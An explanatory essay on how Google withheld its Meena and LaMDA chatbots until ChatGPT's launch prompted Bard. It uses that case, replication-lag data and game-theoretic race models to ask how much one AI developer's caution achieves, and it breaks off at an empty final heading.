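# What Google's withheld chatbots show about AI developers holding back alone

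## How Google held back its chatbots and then released one

Between 2020 and 2022, Google developed chatbots that could hold a conversation on almost any subject. It published papers about them and showed them on stage, but it did not let the public talk to them freely. OpenAI, a younger and smaller company, released its own chatbot, ChatGPT, on 30 November 2022. Within four months, Google opened a competing product, Bard, to the public.

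This is a case of unilateral caution, in which a developer delays, limits or stops something for safety with no assurance that its rivals will do the same. Google had no say over what OpenAI released. How much the episode shows about other AI developers depends on exactly what Google held back and why.

### Meena and LaMDA

A chatbot of this kind is built on a language model, a neural network that learns from a large body of text to predict which word comes next. Google announced Meena on 28 January 2020. It had 2.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and Google trained it on 341 gigabytes of text from public social media conversations. Crowd workers judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to what the other speaker had just said. A reply such as "That's nice" would pass only the first test, because it fits almost any remark. Meena's score,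 the average of the percentages of replies that passed each test, was 79%, against 86% for people. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) reported in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* that Meena scored 23 percentage points above the existing chatbots they tested.

That score measures neither truth nor harm, and Google withheld Meena because of concerns about harm. In *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, a post on Google's research blog, Adiwardana and Luong (2020) cited unsolved problems of safety and bias as the reason for not offering outsiders a demonstration. They added that Google was still considering whether to release the trained model to other researchers, perhaps within months. In April, *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020), a paper on a competing chatbot, noted that Google had not released the model, its set of test conversations,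 or the exact wording of the question put to the raters.

Meena's successor was LaMDA, short for Language Model for Dialogue Applications. Google presented it at its I/O developer conference on 18 May 2021 with two conversations in which the model spoke as the planet Pluto and as a paper airplane (Tech Brew, *Google I/O included a conversation with Pluto*, 2021). No product used LaMDA yet, but 9to5Google reported that Google eventually intended to use it in Assistant, Search and Workspace. Google warned in its announcement, *LaMDA*, that models trained on language can absorb biases, mirror hateful speech and repeat misleading information, and said that reducing such risks was its highest priority.

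Google's own measurements partly supported that warning. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) described a model of up to 137 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as Meena had. Making the model bigger improved the quality of its conversation but did much less for its safety or its groundedness, meaning the share of its replies making claims about the world that were supported by an authoritative source. Fine-tuning, a further round of training on examples labelled by crowd workers, improved every measure, but safety and groundedness stayed below human levels. So by January 2022 Google had published evidence that its chatbot was better at conversation than at being accurate or harmless.

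In 2022 Google invited several authors to try a writing assistant derived from LaMDA, including the novelist Robin Sloan, who found it impressive at first and then disappointing "in a thousand little ways". That summer Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, publicly claimed that LaMDA was sentient. Google fired him, and the affair made LaMDA famous while it was still unreleased. On 25 August Google began to roll out an app called AI Test Kitchen to small groups of users in the United States, who had to request access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google begins rolling out its AI Test Kitchen machine learning app* (2022). The app limited LaMDA to a few structured scenarios and did not offer open conversation. Google extended the app to New Zealand in October and told users that the demonstrations "aren't finished products" (Google, 2022).

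Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research at Google, gave the clearest statement of the company's pre-ChatGPT position in early November 2022, four weeks before the chatbot came out. O'Brien (2023), in *Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle*, quotes him on whether Google wanted people to be able to mass-produce machine-made material without any controls. "The answer to that is no, not at this stage," he said. He did not think it would be responsible for Google to be the one driving that.

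### From ChatGPT to Bard

OpenAI made ChatGPT free to anyone with an internet connection, and within about two months millions of people had tried it. At an all-hands meeting in December, employees asked Google's leaders whether the company had missed its chance. The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT* and Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* both relay CNBC's account of the answer. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet, and Jeff Dean, head of Google's AI work, replied that a company of Google's size had to move "conservatively" because of the "reputational risk". If a Google chatbot produced hateful or false material, people might stop trusting Google's search results too. Dean noted that some of the chatbots already public would "make stuff up" when unsure of an answer. He also said that Google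 was "absolutely looking to get these things out into real products".

Later the same month, Grant and Metz reported in *The New York Times* that Google's management had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. Pichai later said that he had not used the phrase himself, though Fortune (2023) noted that he did not deny that someone had. According to a memo and an audio recording obtained by the *Times*, Pichai upended the work of numerous groups. Google moved staff from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to help develop and release new AI products in time for a conference expected in May. Business Insider's *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback* (2023) reported that the company also called in its two founders, who had stepped back from Alphabet in 2019. In January Google reset how much risk it would accept in releasing AI products, and by the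 end of that month it had instructed one of its AI teams, in an internal memo, to prioritize a response to ChatGPT.

On 6 February 2023, Google announced its response, a chatbot called Bard that was built on LaMDA, in *An important next step on our AI journey* (Pichai, 2023). "Trusted testers" could use Bard at once, and the public would get access in the coming weeks. Google chose a much smaller version of LaMDA that needed less computing power, so that it could serve more people and gather more feedback. Microsoft, which was investing billions of dollars in OpenAI, had planned to unveil a version of its Bing search engine with ChatGPT on 7 February (Search Engine Land, *Why a Google search revolution never happened*).

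Google began giving the public access to Bard on 21 March 2023, 111 days after ChatGPT's release. People in the United States and the United Kingdom could join a waitlist, the Associated Press reported that day in *Google just opened up a waitlist for its ‘Bard’ chatbot* (Liedtke, 2023). Google did not claim to have solved the problem that Dean had raised in December. *Try Bard and share your feedback* (Hsiao and Collins, 2023) warned users that Bard could present false information confidently, and included an example in which it got a houseplant's scientific name wrong. Google relied on lighter protections, such as a limit on the number of exchanges per conversation and a notice that Bard was an experiment.

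### What Google withheld

Google opened Bard 22 months after it announced LaMDA. During that time, it withheld a product from the public, an open-ended chatbot that anyone could use. Withholding in the strict sense means keeping an existing system from the public, which differs from deciding not to train the system at all.

Most of the research was public. The papers on Meena and LaMDA described the models' size, the amount and kind of training text, the network design and the evaluation methods, and the Meena team posted sample conversations online. Both models used the Transformer, a neural network design that Google had invented and made freely available in 2017, and which OpenAI's GPT-3 also uses. Ghahramani praised this openness when he spoke to O'Brien in November 2022, saying that Google led in publishing work that others could build on. Some of the researchers had also left Google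 by the time the LaMDA paper appeared.

Google also kept training language models. It followed Meena with the far larger LaMDA, whose first stage of training alone took nearly 58 days on 1,024 of Google's specialised chips. It kept using language models inside the company, and technology from the LaMDA project was already working "under the covers" of its search engine, as Dean put it. Google therefore did not pause, which would have meant stopping or postponing a system's training or internal use. The distinction matters because a developer that withholds a system keeps gaining capability out of public view, whereas one that pauses gives up some of that progress.

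The change in December 2022 can be described as the start of a race, a competition in which being first or ahead brings a reward, so that each developer gains by taking less care or moving faster. Google had competitors in language models before ChatGPT, but no public chatbot had yet threatened its main business, and waiting seemed to do it little harm. After ChatGPT's release, Grant and Metz wrote of chatbots replacing search engines that "whoever gets there first could be the winner". A company that believed this, rightly or not, had a reason to stop waiting even if its view of LaMDA's faults had not changed.

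### Why Google held back

People who worked at Google disagree about why it held back its chatbots. In April 2026 Pichai told John Collison, host of the podcast Cheeky Pint, that the usual story of Google's missed chance is "a bit misunderstood". By his account, as summarised in The Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026), the company kept back a working chatbot because its answers could still be dangerous or inconsistent. The chatbot had not yet had enough reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers are used to train it. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded Google's AI laboratory DeepMind and later moved to Microsoft, remembers being frustrated. ITPro's *‘LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT’* quotes him saying of LaMDA on another podcast, "We were desperate to try and ship it." He counted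 perhaps half of the people at Google as "brutal skeptics", who expected that the model would never be safe, would always invent facts and would undermine the search business. Advertising brought in more than 80% of Google's revenue in 2021, and a person who gets a full answer from a chatbot has less reason to click on an advertisement. Search Engine Land, relaying a report in *The Wall Street Journal*, describes executives who feared for both search advertising and the company's reputation. Both men have an interest in how the delay is seen, Pichai as prudence and Suleyman, now at a competitor, as timidity. Their accounts are also partly compatible, since the same executive could worry about both false answers and lost advertising.

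### Three limits on the case

No written rule required Google to hold back its chatbots. Its 2018 AI Principles called for AI that is socially beneficial and "built and tested for safety", but they were too general to set a score that a chatbot had to reach before release or a condition under which Google had to keep waiting. Bard's release therefore broke no explicit promise. The case can show how an informal practice fared under competition, but it is much weaker evidence about a developer that has publicly committed to specific thresholds and would have to explain abandoning them.

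Because Google's motives were mixed, we also can't tell from this episode how much pressure it takes to overcome a sincere concern for safety. The sequence of events fits two explanations. Google may have held LaMDA back mainly to protect its advertising. Before ChatGPT launched in November 2022, Google could avoid the threat a chatbot posed to search by not releasing one. Afterwards the threat existed whatever Google did, so withholding LaMDA no longer protected the business. On this reading, no safety motive gave way, because safety was not the main reason for withholding LaMDA. If Pichai's account is right, Google was being cautious about safety and gave up some of that caution because of a competitor.

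LaMDA was also far less dangerous than the most capable models of 2026. Google feared that it would produce false statements, bias and hateful speech, and damage the company's name. These are real harms, but a company can release a product with such faults, apologise and repair it, so Google risked fairly little by giving way. A developer that believed its model could contribute to a catastrophe would have a stronger reason to hold out than Google had. It might also be more tempted to release the model, because a more capable model promises a larger reward to whoever releases it first. Google's conduct in the winter of 2022 does not show whether the reason to hold out or the temptation to release grows faster as models become more capable.

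## What one developer's withholding can prevent

Google's decision to withhold its chatbots from the public could have done good in four ways. Google avoided the harm that its own product would have caused. It may have delayed when anyone could use a chatbot of that quality. It gained time to make the system safer, and it put off the investment and attention that a famous launch attracts. But Google controlled only its own product, so a rival's launch could immediately end some of these benefits.

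### Harm from the developer's own product

A developer that withholds a chatbot from the public prevents it from insulting or misleading them. In 2016 Microsoft ended the public release of its chatbot Tay after users goaded it into responses such as expressing support for Adolf Hitler. According to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* (2023), a republished *Wall Street Journal* report, this worried some Google employees while Google's own chatbot, Meena, was still an internal project. The Meena team wanted to release it at least in a limited form. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager on the project, recalled that Google's leaders refused because Meena did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness.

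Withholding a chatbot may still benefit the public only a little. If people who can't get a chatbot from Google use someone else's, and it has the same faults, they suffer much the same harm. TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot*, written within days of ChatGPT's launch, predicted that OpenAI would take criticism that Google would otherwise have taken. In February 2023 Microsoft limited the length of conversations with its new Bing chatbot because some users had reported disturbing replies. Google's restraint did not protect those users. One company's withholding prevents this kind of harm only for people who then use no chatbot or a safer one.

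### The earliest release date

The public gets a capability on the earliest date that any developer releases it. Suppose that a developer could release a system on date *a* but waits until date *r*, and that the first rival with an equivalent system releases it on date *m*. The developer's wait then delays public access by

*D* = max(0, min(*r*, *m*) − *a*).

If a rival has already released an equivalent, *D* is zero however long the developer waits. If no rival releases one before *r*, the whole wait counts toward *D*. The formula treats *m* as fixed, although rivals may speed up or slow down when they see a competitor holding back.

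Google announced LaMDA on 18 May 2021 and opened Bard, a chatbot based on it, to the public 22 months later, on 21 March 2023. Google's withholding delayed public access to this kind of chatbot by at most about 18 months, because OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 111 days before Bard opened. Counting from January 2020, when Google announced its earlier chatbot Meena, the delay was about 34 months.

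Both figures assume that Google had something fit to release on the day of the announcement, which is doubtful. A Google spokesman told the *Journal* that the researchers' work was interesting but still far from something people could safely rely on every day. In January 2022 Thoppilan and colleagues called their system "not the final version of LaMDA" but a recipe for eventually making production-ready versions. But Blake Lemoine, the engineer who had claimed that LaMDA was sentient, said that Google considered releasing a version at its conference in May 2022 and dropped the idea when his conclusions caused controversy inside the company. He also told TheWrap that LaMDA would "smoke ChatGPT". Outsiders could not use LaMDA freely, so they could not check that claim.

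The figures also rest on the assumption that nobody offered an equivalent before ChatGPT. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 through a programming interface in June 2020, at first only to approved applicants, and dropped the waiting list in November 2021. GPT-3 continued text rather than holding a conversation, but software developers could build chatbots on it. Meta opened a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States in August 2022. Character.AI, a service for talking to invented or famous characters, opened to the public that September.

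The table shows how much the answer depends on these choices. Each cell gives the rounded delay in months for one date when Google might have been ready and one rival system that might count as the first equivalent.

| Google ready at | GPT-3 without a waiting list (Nov 2021) | BlenderBot 3 (Aug 2022) | Character.AI (Sept 2022) | ChatGPT (Nov 2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meena's announcement (Jan 2020) | 22 | 30 | 32 | 34 |
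| LaMDA's announcement (May 2021) | 6 | 15 | 16 | 18 |
| Google's conference (May 2022) | 0 | 3 | 4 | 7 |

Which column is right depends on the harm in question. Someone who wants to fill the internet with machine-written text has little need for a conversational chatbot, so GPT-3's interface was already enough, subject to OpenAI's rules of use. Zoubin Ghahramani, Google's research vice president, raised a similar danger in November 2022, a year after OpenAI had dropped GPT-3's waiting list. If the worry is that ordinary people will believe a chatbot's confident mistakes, ChatGPT is the better end point, because it reached millions of them. The Meena row is the least plausible of the three, since Google built a much larger successor before it released anything. That leaves a delay of perhaps half a year to a year and a half for general-purpose chatbots, and less for text in bulk.

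### What Google did with the time

Google used part of the delay for safety work, which the LaMDA paper describes. Thoppilan and colleagues first listed rules that the chatbot should never break. The rules covered misinformation, unjust treatment of groups of people, and harmful content such as medical advice or instructions for violence. Crowd workers then held about 8,000 conversations with LaMDA. Some were ordinary chats, some touched on sensitive topics, and in others the workers tried to provoke a violation. Other workers checked each reply against the rules, and a reply counted as safe on a rule if at least two of three workers saw no violation.

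The team used these marks to train LaMDA to predict how safe a reply was. The model generated several candidate replies and discarded any whose predicted safety fell below a threshold. It ranked the rest by quality, giving sensibleness three times the weight of either specificity or interest.

False statements needed a different remedy, because a language model can produce a plausible sentence that no source supports. The team gave LaMDA a search system, a calculator and a translator, and trained it to check its drafts with them. In one conversation about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, LaMDA drafted a reply saying she had inspired the painter Joan Miró, whose active years ended before her first solo exhibitions. The model ran two searches, found no support, and replaced the claim with a remark about her background in Japanese flower arrangement, with a link to the source.

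After this training, known sources supported only 73.2% of the replies that made claims about the outside world. In a separate test, LaMDA played Mount Everest and taught facts about the mountain. Raters found 65% of its messages helpful, against 18% for the version without the extra training, but about 30% of its responses contained facts that they could not trace to a known source. The extra training used little data, less than 0.001% of the amount used in the first stage.

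This is progress, but a company can't do all such work in private. The LaMDA team noted that most of its testers found common problems and missed rare ones. Millions of users will find rare problems much faster, which is an argument for releasing a system early and in stages. But those problems may also harm the users who find them.

It is harder to establish whether any of this work made rivals' systems safer. Google published its safety method, which could help a rival's users only if the rival adopted it. But Google told participants in the safety conversations that it would not release the data outside the company. A rival that wanted to copy the method would therefore have had to collect its own data, a process that Thoppilan and colleagues described as expensive, slow and complex.

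OpenAI was also doing similar work. The LaMDA paper cites WebGPT, an OpenAI system that searched the web and cited its sources, and an OpenAI study that changed a model's behaviour through additional training. But ChatGPT had no internet access when it launched, so it could not check its drafts against search results as LaMDA did. There is little public evidence that Google's waiting lowered the risk from ChatGPT.

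Holding back did not clearly improve Google's own product either. Google said it had improved LaMDA's safety and accuracy over the years, but Fox Business noted that Google's and Microsoft's chatbot previews in February 2023 both contained factual errors.

### Investment and attention

A research paper and a popular product can be based on much the same technology and affect investors very differently. Google announced Meena and LaMDA, and OpenAI sold access to GPT-3, but none of these set off anything like the rush that followed ChatGPT. The delay in investment and attention therefore ended when ChatGPT launched, even if an earlier system had already given the public an equivalent capability.

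An earlier Google launch might have started the rush sooner. Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, two of the researchers behind LaMDA, were looking for ways to put it into Google Assistant, a voice helper with more than 500 million monthly users, as early as 2020. But a poor chatbot could also have put investors off, as Tay's failure might have done. It's also unclear whether the delay was good, because it postponed the interest of lawmakers and of people who might have worked on safety, as well as money for more capable models. A long delay might also make the eventual launch more abrupt.

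### How the technology left Google

While Google kept its chatbots from the public, other companies could learn how to build them from its papers. The Transformer paper had been public since 2017. In *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up* (2023), the *Washington Post* reported that Jeff Dean told his staff at Google that OpenAI had kept up by reading their papers. Dean's staff had published nearly 500 since 2019. The LaMDA paper even gave the number of layers in the network and the formula for ranking replies.

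OpenAI had already trained a model on a similar scale to LaMDA by the time Google published LaMDA's details. Thoppilan and colleagues calculated that the first stage of LaMDA's training took about 3.55 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, only 13% more than OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. The Transformer paper probably helped OpenAI far more than the later papers on chatbots did. By 2020 Google could no longer have kept the Transformer design to itself, whatever it did with Meena.

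Staff who left Google also took their know-how with them. De Freitas had started Meena as a side project, and Shazeer had helped develop the Transformer. They asked Google to give outside researchers access to the chatbot and later asked it to offer a public demonstration. Fox Business reports that executives repeatedly turned them down. When they prepared to leave, Pichai personally asked them to stay and keep working on LaMDA, but he did not promise to release it. They left in late 2021. "We'd probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup," Shazeer said later. They incorporated Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, that November.

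About ten months after they founded the company, the public could use its chatbots. Google still had LaMDA's parameters and training data, but it had lost two of the people who best understood how to build such a system, partly because it was withholding the product. In the formula, withholding can bring *m* forward, since researchers who want the public to use their work have a reason to leave and become the rival. Better pay won't necessarily keep researchers who want a launch.

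### Google's later limits on publication

After ChatGPT, Google began to withhold research as well. In February 2023, Dean told his staff to hold off sharing their work outside the company. Google would now release papers only after it had had the chance to use their findings in its own products, according to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*, which relays the *Post*'s reporting. Google had been open about research and cautious about products, but it was now sharing less research and launching products faster.

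In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, from interviews with seven current and former DeepMind scientists, that the laboratory had tightened its vetting of papers. The scientists said the changes were meant to protect the company's lead, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). DeepMind also put a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now," one current researcher said, in an extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025).

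An embargo of this kind might slow rivals down, but it can also stop safety findings from spreading. The researchers said DeepMind held back work that showed weaknesses in OpenAI's models and work that made Google's own models look worse, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Users of OpenAI's models would have benefited if OpenAI had read about those weaknesses. A company that withheld research for safety would want to keep back methods that make models more capable and publish the flaws it finds. DeepMind's rules, at least as these researchers describe them, followed commercial interest instead.

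Secrecy may also drive staff away from a laboratory. Fortune (2026) reports figures from the research firm Zeki on researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind over the previous 12 months. A quarter went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Zeki's researchers suggested that the publication rules had made DeepMind less attractive to people who want to do research. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but rivals were also competing hard for these people, so the figures can't show how many left because of the rules. If the rules did drive some of them to competitors, those employees took with them knowledge that DeepMind had kept out of its papers.

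### How fast rivals catch up in 2026

The benefit of withholding now depends heavily on replication lag, the time rivals need to match a capability that one developer has reached. This lag is easiest to measure for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* compares models on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks. Open models took more than a year to reach the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Then DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released the first really capable open reasoning model four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, although it did not fully catch up.

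Broader measures show a similar lag today. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into one index of capability, found that the best open models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Its October 2025 estimate was three months. However, an open model can match a closed model's overall score and still be well behind at a particular dangerous task.

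The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how far open models lag behind closed ones on cyberattacks. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber skills at six to seven months for a newer model, GLM-5.3.

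Other closed developers can catch up even faster. In April 2026, AISI saw some of its largest jumps in cyber capability from two models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish, and GPT-5.5 was the second. With a rival that close, one developer's withholding would delay the capability by weeks.

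For malicious use, however, the date when an open-weight model is released may matter more. A company that runs a closed model can monitor its users, block some requests and withdraw the model. Once it publishes the parameters, it permanently loses those powers, and users can remove the safeguards. A closed rival's launch might therefore give the public a capability, with some safeguards, months before criminals can get an unprotected version.

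The lag could be longer than these averages for a model that its developer withholds. The averages measure the time from one public release to another, and a release itself helps rivals. They can train their own models on the released model's answers, a practice called distillation. Epoch AI lists distillation, along with talent, as a possible way for open-model companies to keep up. Distillation is much harder without public access to the model.

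The hardest capabilities may also take longer to copy. AISI warned that its figures do not predict whether open models will match the jumps of April 2026. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was still significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. The two institutes then tested Kimi K3, a stronger open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 41 flaws in the code of the Chrome browser. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it probably understated their abilities.

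If the gap is roughly four months, a developer that withheld a leading model today for 22 months, as Google did with LaMDA, would see an open equivalent about 18 months before its own release. It would also have little time for safety work like Google's on LaMDA, since Google published those results eight months after announcing the model. A gap of four to seven months could still be useful for a narrower job. AISI describes it as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools.

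The repairs also have to reach users in time. In an October 2026 report, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, after the fixes were public but before users had received the update.

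## How rivals respond when one developer slows down

When one developer holds back, a rival may see an opening and speed up, so the cautious developer gains less time than it expected. The rival may instead feel less pressure and slow down too, in which case caution does more good than one company could do alone. Mathematical models of AI races differ on which response to expect, mostly because they rest on different assumptions about what the winner gets, what competitors know about each other, and whether a disaster would hurt everyone.

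### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes one of the simplest such races, in which several teams compete to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

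Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one of *n* teams lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, so the extra risk of disaster lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when the safety level is *s* = *μ*/(*en*). This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. The probability of disaster is then 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*.

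Adding teams therefore makes disaster more likely. With *e* and *μ* both equal to 1, the probability of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. A larger *μ* makes the race safer, because skill then decides the outcome and a team gains little by skimping on precautions.

Information about rivals usually makes the race more dangerous. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to a race with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2.

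| What each team knows | Disaster, two teams | Disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. When everyone's capability is public, the leader takes only as many precautions as it can without losing its lead over the runner-up, so the danger is greatest when the two are close. But if enmity is low and skill matters little, a race with public capabilities can be safer than one in which each team knows only its own.

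The paper does not cover a single team that commits itself to caution, but its assumptions are enough to work out an example. If two teams know neither their own capability nor each other's, and *e* and *μ* equal 1, both choose a safety level *s* of 0.5 and the probability of disaster is 50%. If one team then publicly bound itself to complete safety and its rival changed nothing, the rival would win seven times out of eight, and the probability of disaster would fall only to 44%. But the rival's best choice is now to raise its own safety to about 0.82, because it will probably win anyway and so has less reason to risk disaster. The probability of disaster then falls to about 12%, and even the cautious team's expected payoff rises, from 0.25 to 0.33.

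This works only if the cautious team cannot change its mind. Once the rival has settled on 0.82, the cautious team would gain by cutting its own safety to about 0.7. The rival would then cut its safety too, and step by step both would return to 0.5. Without a binding written rule, Google could not have drawn this response from a rival that reasoned the same way.

### What a month of delay costs a racing lab

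In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models a race between frontier AI developers during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses the share *x* of its computing power that goes to making its models more capable, and keeps that share fixed throughout. Safety research always gets 5%, and customers get the rest. At full speed, when half of all compute goes to capability research, the period lasts 18 months.

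A catastrophe at any lab wipes out every lab's stake. Slower research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability, but it also keeps dangerous systems in use for longer. In Gan's baseline, the added safety knowledge outweighs the longer exposure, so delay lowers the total hazard.

The model needs these symbols:

- *N* is the number of labs.
- *r* is the monthly discount rate, the fraction by which a payoff loses value when it comes a month later.
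- Π is a commercial prize that one lab wins, and *B* is what each lab is worth without it, provided that no catastrophe happens.
- *π* = Π/(Π + *NB*) is the prize's share of the industry's total value.
- *κ* measures how much an early arrival helps a lab to win the prize. Each month of head start multiplies its odds against a rival by *e*^*κ*, where *e* is now the mathematical constant 2.718.
- *V* is the value of a month, meaning the reduction in the industry's total hazard for each month by which all labs delay.

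A lab that arrives a month later than planned loses *r* because it has to wait for its payoff. It also loses some of its chance at the prize. When the labs are level, each wins with probability 1/*N*, and a month's delay costs a lab *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N* of its expected payoff. In return the hazard falls, but only by *V*/*N*, since each lab is the source of one *N*th of it. The lab accepts the delay if *V*/*N* is at least as large as the two losses together. Multiplying by *N* gives

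*V* ≥ *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

Gan calls the right-hand side the racing hurdle. Under a common rule, which limits every lab, all labs arrive later together. Each lab's odds of winning the prize stay the same, the hazard falls by the full *V*, and the hurdle is just *r*.

The baseline has three labs, a discount rate of 0.25% a month, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5. With these values, a lab one year ahead of two level rivals wins the prize 55% of the time. The term *Nr* is 0.75% and the contest term is 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5%. A racing lab therefore accepts another month of delay only if the delay would cut the hazard by about 8.3 percentage points, 33 times the 0.25 points required under a common rule.

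Racing labs put 50% of their compute into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. The common rule that maximizes the labs' joint profits cuts that share to 0.06% and the probability of catastrophe to 6%. The period still ends after 69 months, because computing power keeps growing and AI keeps speeding up research. If the rule can delay arrival by at most a year, the lowest possible probability of catastrophe is 47%.

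The labs race this fast because each lab counts only a third of the hazard it adds and because each can take the prize from the others. Without the contest for the prize, labs would use 0.33% of their compute for capability research, and the probability of catastrophe would be 12%. If the contest remained but each lab counted all the hazard from its own research, they would use 3.1%, and the probability would be 33%. So even labs that counted all the hazard they added would go much faster than under a common rule.

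Like Armstrong and colleagues, Gan finds that more competitors make things worse. Going from two labs to four raises the hurdle from 5% to 10.6% a month and the probability of catastrophe from 53% to 81%.

### One lab slows and two keep racing

Suppose that one of the three labs slows down and the other two can respond as they like. Gan's results for three degrees of restraint are below, all starting from a race in which each lab uses 50% and the probability of catastrophe is 75%.

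| Restrained lab's research share | Share its rivals then choose | Catastrophe, one lab restrained | Catastrophe, same limit on all three | Part of the common rule's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

In the first row, one lab nearly stops, its rivals go from 50% to 35%, and the probability falls by 18 percentage points. The same limit on all three labs would lower it by 69 points, so one lab's restraint achieves about 27% of that reduction.

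If the restrained lab's two rivals had stayed at 50%, they would still have produced two thirds of the original hazard, and the probability of catastrophe would have been about 61%. So about 14 points of that 18-point benefit come from the lab that slowed down, and only about four from its rivals' response.

The rivals respond weakly because they are still racing each other. When the restrained lab drops out of contention, each rival's chance of winning rises from one third to nearly one half. In Gan's formulas, this lowers each rival's hurdle only from 8.3% to about 7.5% a month, which is about 30 times the hurdle under a common rule.

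They could also have responded by speeding up. A lab's better odds affect it in two ways. A small head start now moves those odds further, since a head start matters most in an even contest. That is a reason to speed up. But the lab also expects to win more, and a catastrophe would take all of it away, which is a reason to slow down. For a small act of restraint among level labs, the rivals slow down if

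Π/*B* > *N*(*N* − 2)

and speed up if Π/*B* is smaller. With two labs the right-hand side is zero, so the remaining rival always slows. With three labs the prize has to be worth more than three times *B*, with four labs eight times, and with five labs fifteen times. In a crowded field, then, a modest gesture by one lab is more likely to make the others go faster.

Gan's baseline sets Π at exactly three times *B*, so small acts of restraint by one of the three labs have no effect on its rivals at first. The rivals slow down in the table because the restraint there is large. In this model, whether a rival speeds up or slows down depends on the size of a commercial prize that nobody has measured.

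### How much depends on the inputs

Gan describes the baseline as an illustration. The 75% figure is a judgement taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research, and chose *κ* so the model would produce that share. The 8.3% hurdle is therefore the one labs would need to have if they raced at that speed under that much danger, not a measurement of how any company makes decisions.

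A less dangerous technology narrows the gap between racing and the common rule. When Gan sets the probability of catastrophe at full speed to 25%, the racing hurdle falls to 1.7% a month, about seven times the common rule's. The common rule then lowers the probability from 25% to 3.8%, a drop of 21 points. If the probability at full speed is below about 12%, no value of *κ* reproduces the assumed race. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10%, though Gan argues that the model's figure should be higher because it assumes a full-speed takeoff.

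Each lab also fixes its research share at the start, so it can't watch a rival slow down for six months and then respond. Revenue from customers doesn't count towards what the labs try to maximise. Each of the three labs carries exactly a third of the hazard, so the one that slows removes nearly a third of it. If the most cautious developer's research were also the least dangerous, its restraint would remove less.

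### What carries over to a withheld chatbot

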